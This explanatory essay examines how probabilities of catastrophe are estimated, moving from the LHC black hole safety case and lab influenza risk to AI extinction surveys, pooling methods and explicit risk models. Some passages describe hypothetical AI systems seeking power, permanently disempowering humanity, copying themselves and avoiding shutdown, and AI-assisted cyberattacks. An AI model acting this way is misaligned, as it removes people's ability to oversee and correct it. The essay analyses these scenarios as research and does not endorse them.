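CERN's safety case for the LHC also changed. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), its 2003 report relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, while the 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays. Nobody has directly observed this evaporation, known as Hawking radiation. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) explained why they expected such black holes to evaporate, then considered what would follow if they did not.

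One complication is that black holes made by cosmic rays would move fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas some made by a collider could be slow enough to stay. The argument therefore has several layers:

- Black holes should decay almost instantly.
- If they do not, they should also keep the electric charge that most would start with, because they would lose it through a quantum process much like evaporation. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived.
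- If they are somehow both stable and neutral, their growth depends on the size of the extra dimensions of space that would allow a collider to make them. If the relevant distance is below 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the Sun's lifetime. If it is above 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

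If three arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake common to all three, the total is at least 1 in 10,000. The first two layers of CERN's argument do better than independent arguments in one respect, because the discovery that black holes do not evaporate would defeat the first but strengthen the second. The third relies mostly on astronomy and well-tested physics. A shared mistake is still possible, partly because Mangano co-wrote both the paper and CERN's report.

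Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC safety case was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive the risk had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a value that low. They seem too pessimistic. Even with a flawed safety case, a black hole disaster would require the LHC to produce black holes, which Einstein's theory rules out unless there are extra dimensions. The black holes would then have to be stable, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. Each condition lowers the chance of disaster given a flaw, although nobody has published a number for that chance.

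Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument about untested physics can support an overall probability that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is dozens of orders of magnitude larger.

Experts' direct judgements can be just as extreme. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 20 physicists how likely it was that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay if our vacuum is unstable. Eleven answered 0 percent, while a few gave 90 percent or more. The question concerned the far future and has no bearing on today's colliders. But the answers conflict, so some of the physicists must be nearly certain of something false, which is a reason to distrust an estimate of zero.

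### Laboratory-made influenza

Several laboratories have altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that such work would start a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who runs such experiments at Erasmus MC, answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). Both papers multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads.

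| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory per year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that it then spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Both, per laboratory per year | 0.01–0.1% | At most 3 in 100 billion |

Fouchier expressed the result as less than one escape every 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000 at the first step and 20,000 at the second, so the difference is mainly in what happens after someone is infected.

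For the first step, both sides used the same US records, which show four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at the relevant safety level. Fouchier noted that none of the four infections involved a virus, and counted fewer than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then divided by 10 for his laboratory's extra precautions, and reduced the result further for vaccination (65 percent effective) and antiviral drugs (80 percent). For the second step, he started from the earlier paper's range of 5 to 60 percent. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

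The factors of 10, 100 and 100 together contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor arbitrary, and put the reduction from drugs and vaccines at 5 to 8 instead of 100. They added that no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with any rate up to 3 in 2,044. That is about 1 in 700, only slightly lower than their own figure of 1 in 500.

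Their most important objection to the model is that Fouchier's safeguards work only if the infection happens in his laboratory and someone notices it. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of containment, believing it was harmless. Vaccinating staff in the original laboratory does not protect people in a laboratory that receives such material.

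Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but put the chance of spread at 10 percent. For one laboratory, that gives one pandemic in 10 million years, a rate over 3,000 times Fouchier's highest figure. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier conceded that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures cannot stop deliberate theft. He still put the chance of spread at about 1 in 100,000.

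Under the formula, even a small chance that his argument is flawed can raise the overall risk far above his estimate. Suppose that chance is 1 percent, and that the risk if the argument is flawed is the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million per laboratory per year, more than 30,000 times his highest figure. Accident records provide some basis for estimating P(X|not A) here, which is an advantage over the collider case.

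Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also rough, and they listed reasons it might be too high. For example, a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such US research at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. For the 15 laboratories that Klotz counted under a US funding pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply 0.15 to 1.5 percent a year, and Fouchier's imply less than one in a billion. Compared with Gryphon's estimate, Lipsitch and Inglesby's is somewhat too high and Fouchier's is too low by a factor of tens of thousands.

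### Can the method inflate any risk?

P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is usually a guess, so someone who wants a frightening number could choose a high one. Even then, a possible flaw can add at most P(not A) to the total. Anyone who raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a hundred on these grounds must therefore claim at least about a one in a hundred chance that the argument is flawed, and critics can ask why. When nobody can defend a value for P(X|not A), a report can instead state how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC.

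They also considered the worry that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not end the world. They answered that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the risks cancel. This answer works for pencils but helps less with a new technology for which someone has proposed a mechanism, however speculative, because the reader then has to judge that mechanism.

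The argument also applies to itself. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should take reported figures at face value, the one in a billion from their example becomes about one in 10 million. The method still allows belief in some tiny probabilities. People rightly accept that a lottery ticket's chance of winning is one in many millions, because they understand the draw and have seen it repeated.

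Doubt about an argument also lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose a calculation gives a 99.9999 percent chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. The overall probability falls to about 99.5 percent, which raises the chance of escape from one in a million to one in 200. The same doubt changes a reported 10 percent only to 10.4 percent. The correction matters most for people whose P(doom), their personal probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is very close to 0 or 100 percent.

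## Where do the probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

Most published figures for P(doom) are judgements that AI researchers, forecasters or members of the public gave when asked for a probability, usually without calculating it. The answers range from 0 to 100 percent. Much of this variation reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from the wording of the question, the form of the answer and who agreed to take part.

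### Recent panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts, set up LEAP to follow opinion over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert in LEAP's spring 2026 survey gave these probabilities:

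| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could quote either 0.08 percent or 10 percent as "what experts think", figures that differ by a factor of 125. Reducing the table to one figure for 2100 would require a probability for each scenario, and an earlier attempt to report such probabilities went wrong. LEAP had asked its members what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23 percent probability. But if every expert foresaw a borderline case that 23 percent of the panel would call rapid, they would all answer 23 percent, even though none expected most of the panel to call it rapid. The discussion under the institute's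 *Introducing LEAP* records that critics including titotal pointed out the mistake and that the institute corrected the wording.

The best-known figure, 5 percent, comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15 percent of them took part. Each respondent received one of three questions at random, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

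| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

For the first question, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In another question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 percent among five outcomes. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

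A survey with a different design seems to contradict these results, but both sets of answers could come from the same people. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, relying on an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than a probability. They concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers suggest researchers are not. Yet someone who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5 percent likely may well name misinformation as the main worry. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other listed danger. Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first, so they cannot establish that researchers think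 a catastrophe is improbable.

Opinion may also have moved since 2023, when 35 percent of researchers said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much to measure the change, and researchers' preferences about speed do not show how probable they think a catastrophe is.

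### Forecasters and experts argue it out

A survey respondent typically spends a few minutes on the question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, from June to October 2022. They forecast, discussed and revised in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. These were their medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

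| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters', but the wide interval means the true gap could be much smaller. The contrast with the 15 general existential risk experts is clearer, although people who expect a catastrophe are probably more likely to choose that career. Months of discussion barely changed either side's estimates. Their records help little in choosing between them, because they were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

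Some readers of the results suspected that the participants had not engaged properly with the arguments. In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, might not be enough even for a clever newcomer. The institute had already run a follow-up project that bears on this idea, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

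The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

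| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The gap also does not show how far apart experts are in general, since the institute had picked these 22 people because they disagreed.

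The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair from opposite sides, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their probabilities from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Disputes about AI's near-term economic effects mattered even less.

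### What moves the answers

Superforecasters think AI is unlikely to end humanity but likely to do serious harm. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about 2.1 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, more than five times the figure for extinction. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, and the median member of the public gave 35 percent.

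The 2023 survey combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and newspapers that shorten this to "extinction" misreport it. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about it that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents wrote that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three statements researchers made that year, which show how much an estimate's time limit and conditions matter. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent, with no time limit in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation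 or coordinated slowdown. The first two estimates may be consistent, because a constant risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. Comparing Williams's figure with either would require an estimate of how likely regulation or a slowdown is.

Small changes of wording can also matter. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the survey's median was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI advances in general. The share of respondents who gave about 10 percent or more was only slightly higher for loss of control, at 51 percent compared with 47 percent. Because people favour round numbers, the median jumped from 5 to 10 when that share passed one half. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine, but chance alone would produce a difference in shares at least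 this large about one time in ten. Reporting the shares would have been more informative than reporting the medians alone.

The same researchers were much less consistent about timing. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116. Their answers about tasks also depended on the question's format. Respondents who named the year when the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

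The tournament's organisers found an even larger effect when they polled the public about extinction. One group answered in percentages, while another first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A percentage scale makes 1 percent feel like the smallest sensible answer, and the lightning example suggests that a disaster should have a tiny probability.

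AI Impacts doubts that this undermines the researchers' 5 percent. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and many respondents gave 10 percent or more, which can hardly be an attempt to express a tiny chance. This is a good argument that many researchers see a substantial risk, but a weaker defence of the exact number. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though respondents' expected date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between the last two. Some respondents may write "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

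### Who agrees to answer

Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent. Researchers gave a mean of 16.2 percent on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. The audience's question also offered ranges instead of a free choice of number and included the word "unimpeded", and AI had advanced since 2023, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

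People can also select themselves out of a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

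To guard against this kind of bias, AI Impacts paid respondents and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore probably did not produce the result, but we can't tell from this comparison how people who refused the survey would have answered.

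In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If only 48 percent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent, so a modest difference between the two groups would be enough to change the headline result. But AI Impacts inferred from a tiny informal poll that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, and it considers even that unlikely. If all of that tenth would have answered below 5 percent and the rest resembled the respondents, 53 percent of those invited would still have given at least a 5 percent chance. The survey therefore supports the claim that concern is widespread among AI researchers, but "half of them" is more precise than a 15 percent response rate allows. AI Impacts reports a response rate of only 4 percent for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues,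 so its results call for even more caution.

### Turning 0.1 percent and 25 percent into one number

Someone who wants a single probability from the adversarial collaboration has to pool the two groups' answers, and the result depends heavily on the rule. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

(0.1% + 25%) / 2 ≈ 12.6%

Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them and taking the square root. A probability of 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999, and 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3:

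√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 1/55, which is a probability of about 1.8%

The average is right for someone who thinks that one of the two groups is correct but cannot tell which. If each group is equally likely to be correct, the probability of catastrophe is half of 0.1 percent plus half of 25 percent. Ord and colleagues used the same reasoning to combine the case where a safety argument is sound with the case where it is flawed.

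The geometric mean instead suits cases where everyone has roughly the same evidence and their answers differ through random error. Estimates of small probabilities tend to be wrong by a factor, so they may be ten times too high as easily as ten times too low. The arithmetic mean gives the high errors far more weight than the low ones, while the geometric mean of the odds treats them alike.

The table shows how the rules respond to changes in the answers:

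| Answers | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 25% (start of the project) | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.12% and 20% (end of the project) | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.001% and 25% | 12.5% | 0.18% |
| Nine people at 0.1% and one at 25% | 2.6% | 0.18% |

If the sceptics lowered their estimate a hundredfold, the average would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall by a factor of ten. A single answer of 0 percent can force the geometric mean to zero, whatever the others think. Answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0 to 100 percent, so their geometric mean is undefined unless someone first changes or removes the extreme answers.

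The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose researchers discover something to which everyone gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a catastrophe. The sceptics should move from 0.1 to 1 percent and the worried from 25 to 77 percent, for an arithmetic mean of 39 percent. Averaging first and then updating the 12.6 percent gives 59 percent instead. The geometric mean of the odds gives 15 percent in either order. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the discovery surprised the worried group less, which is a reason to trust that group more. If the weights change accordingly, the arithmetic mean is 59 percent in either order.

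For the adversarial collaboration, the average seems the better choice, because the two groups hold different theories about the world and their answers do not look like noisy versions of a shared view. Within each group, where people reason in similar ways, the geometric mean is more reasonable. But the 12.6 percent figure weights the two groups equally, and they were equal in size only because the institute recruited 11 people for each. The last row of the table shows that the choice of weights matters as much as the choice between the average and the geometric mean.

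No organiser can settle these choices for every reader, so organisers should publish the individual answers along with any pooled figure. Readers can then apply another pooling rule, see whether the answers form one cluster or two, and check how much a few extreme answers affect the result. AI Impacts made its survey data public, so Kauk could compare the full range of answers with those from another source three years later. Rosenberg and colleagues devote an appendix to individual forecasts. Answers can be published without names, which may make people more candid.

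### Why the answers are so far apart

Estimates differ between studies partly because the studies ask different questions, but in the adversarial collaboration everyone answered the same question and the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of 250. The groups agreed more closely on other questions. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median probability for these was 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent.

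Much of the dispute is therefore about speed and severity. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected it in 2045. Because 2100 falls between those dates, a question that ends in that year makes a disagreement about timing look like one about whether catastrophe is likely at all.

The groups' dates reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and little that happens by 2030 is likely to refute either. The participants' forecasts also suggested that their peers influenced them, since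 one of the most informative discoveries for each group would be that its peers had changed their minds.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Teaching them these ideas might change some answers, but in the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had not. The sceptics in the collaboration also hardly changed their estimates after 80 hours of work. No amount of reading can show experts how a technology that does not exist yet will behave or how governments will respond. The spread of answers may even understate this uncertainty, because each respondent in the 2023 survey gave a single probability, whereas the climate scientists in Kriegler's survey gave ranges.

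Even if estimates agreed, they would not necessarily be better informed. In November 2026 Kauk put the first question from the 2023 survey to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. The models learned from much the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Someone who asks several chatbots for a second opinion on P(doom) may therefore get answers that repeat the human surveys but omit most of the disagreement in them.

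## Do explicit models of AI risk improve on judgement?

An explicit model of AI risk splits the question into parts, puts a number on each and combines them by a stated rule. Researchers have built three main kinds: chains of conditional probabilities, calculations that turn test results into expected losses, and extrapolations of AI progress. All three still depend on judgement, often for the inputs that matter most.

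### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known chain of probabilities is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
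|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
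| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each of the six numbers, but none is a measurement. At the third step, Carlsmith expects a fully safe system to be very hard to build, but also expects ordinary testing, regulation and fear of liability to discourage people from deploying many of the dangerous systems. At the fifth, the reason is that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the end of human control.

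The product was about 1 percent with low values for the steps and about 40 percent with high values. Such a range is hard to avoid when multiplying six probabilities, because an average of 46 percent per step gives 1 percent and an average of 86 percent gives 40 percent. Carlsmith also admitted that the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood".

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent, but the updated report still lists the old probabilities for the steps. Raising both of the 40 percent steps to 57 percent would produce the new total, but so would many other changes. Readers therefore cannot tell which steps Carlsmith reconsidered, even though a chain of steps ought to show this.

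### How long chains go wrong

A chain describes only one route to the outcome. It omits others, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity when the incentives are weak. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the chain. But it is a lower bound only if the six judgements are right, and if they are too high, the true risk may be below 5 percent.

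The estimate for a single step in a chain can also leave out routes past that step. Suppose there are three independent routes, each of which works 20 percent of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that assigning such a step one small probability understates the risk.

People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. For example, AI might be easy to control, with each of three steps towards disaster having a 10 percent chance, or hard to control, with each having a 90 percent chance. If these two cases are equally likely, each step has a 50 percent chance before anything happens, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so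 the second step has an 82 percent chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89 percent chance. The correct probability of all three steps is therefore 36.5 percent, almost three times as high.

Using more steps can by itself lower the final probability, because many people hesitate to call anything 99 percent likely. Someone who gives every step 90 percent gets 53 percent from six steps and 12 percent from twenty, even if the twenty steps only divide the same story more finely. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't affect the estimate, since Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the numbers consistent. Merging steps also has a drawback, because it is easier to overlook how many things have to happen when the chain is short.

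These faults mostly lower the product, but other influences can raise it. Carlsmith pointed out, for example, that the friends and colleagues who discussed the argument were already worried about AI.

### Does spread in the answers lower the risk?

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, kept Carlsmith's structure but replaced the single values with the answers of 42 people interested in AI risk. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. Its question differed from Carlsmith's in that it assumed someone invents AI with general abilities, set no deadline, and excluded people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7 percent.

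Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, slightly more than half of the products were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Most of the small products were due to a single low answer. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and the sixth answer cannot raise that product because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Bates chose the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6 percent, as the headline figure.

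The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent depends heavily on that choice. When the draws are independent, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, however widely the answers vary. Spread alone therefore does not lower the average risk, which Bates put at perhaps 15 percent. The ordinary average is the right one for someone who thinks one view is correct but cannot tell which, as with the sceptics and the worried group in the adversarial collaboration.

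A defender can answer that the survey responses are noisy forecasts, for which the geometric mean is often reasonable, and that Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average. But Bates concluded from the distribution that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, which treats disagreement among 42 people as if it were a set of possible worlds. Most of the 5,000 combinations also mix answers from several people, so they may describe views that nobody holds. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain, and random mixing separates those beliefs. Bates acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are correlated, and that the essay tested only one basic structure, because a search of two online forums had found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that reused it.

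Respondents to the survey also estimated the overall probability directly. Their average was 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from the chain. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the averages were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Both gaps are in the direction we would expect from the faults of long chains, but with so few people they could have other causes.

### From test scores to expected losses

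Cyberattacks happen every day, so a model of AI-assisted attacks can start from real losses. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked experts what AI systems' test results implied for one step of a six-part scenario. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the idea to nine complete scenarios. In each one:

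expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, from incident statistics, case studies and expert review. It then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task on one of two standard tests (benchmarks). Finally, it used a computer to draw values from the experts' ranges many times, producing a distribution of losses.

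Test scores are measured, but converting a score into a factor takes judgement because, according to Murray and colleagues, no objectively verifiable data link the two. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario about ransomware against small firms. The specialists then discussed their answers and estimated again. One gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

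Estimating the other eight scenarios would have taken far more of the specialists' time, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of how much AI raises the total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten.

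The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses that pull up an average. The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

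Anterola and colleagues went on to put a dollar figure on a particular AI system. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 to a limited group, would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. Two important inputs came from outside the paper:

- An estimate of current losses, $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
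- The results of a simulated 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts.

The authors themselves chose how to divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, how much AI would add to each, and how far restrictions on access would reduce the harm. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help, even though 73 percent of the headline figure comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they think AI defences are most mature.

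In the paper, the estimated success rate of an attack depends heavily on the source of the input. Multiplying borrowed expert estimates for each phase of an attack gives about 8 percent, while the simulated attack gives 60 percent, which is the number used in the headline. Neither is the real-world rate, because the expert estimates were for a different kind of attack and the simulation was a controlled exercise.

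Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim from the calculation, that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm. The claim holds across the whole interval for current losses. Even at the low end, $100 billion, the added harm is $13.6 billion, so their other choices would have to inflate it nearly 14-fold for the claim to fail. They found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support any number.

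### Extrapolating AI progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might soon surpass people at almost everything. One of the models behind its dates extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems, which METR had measured for past systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The modellers had to judge how long a horizon would amount to superhuman programming and what curve the horizon would follow until then.

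They gave substantial probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon is infinite after 50 months. The table shows how long it takes to reach 128 hours from three starting points, two of which are deliberately absurd. The five months and the target are round numbers chosen for illustration.

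| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35 months | 26 months |
| 14 seconds | 75 months | 40 months |
| 0.05 seconds | 115 months | 46 months |

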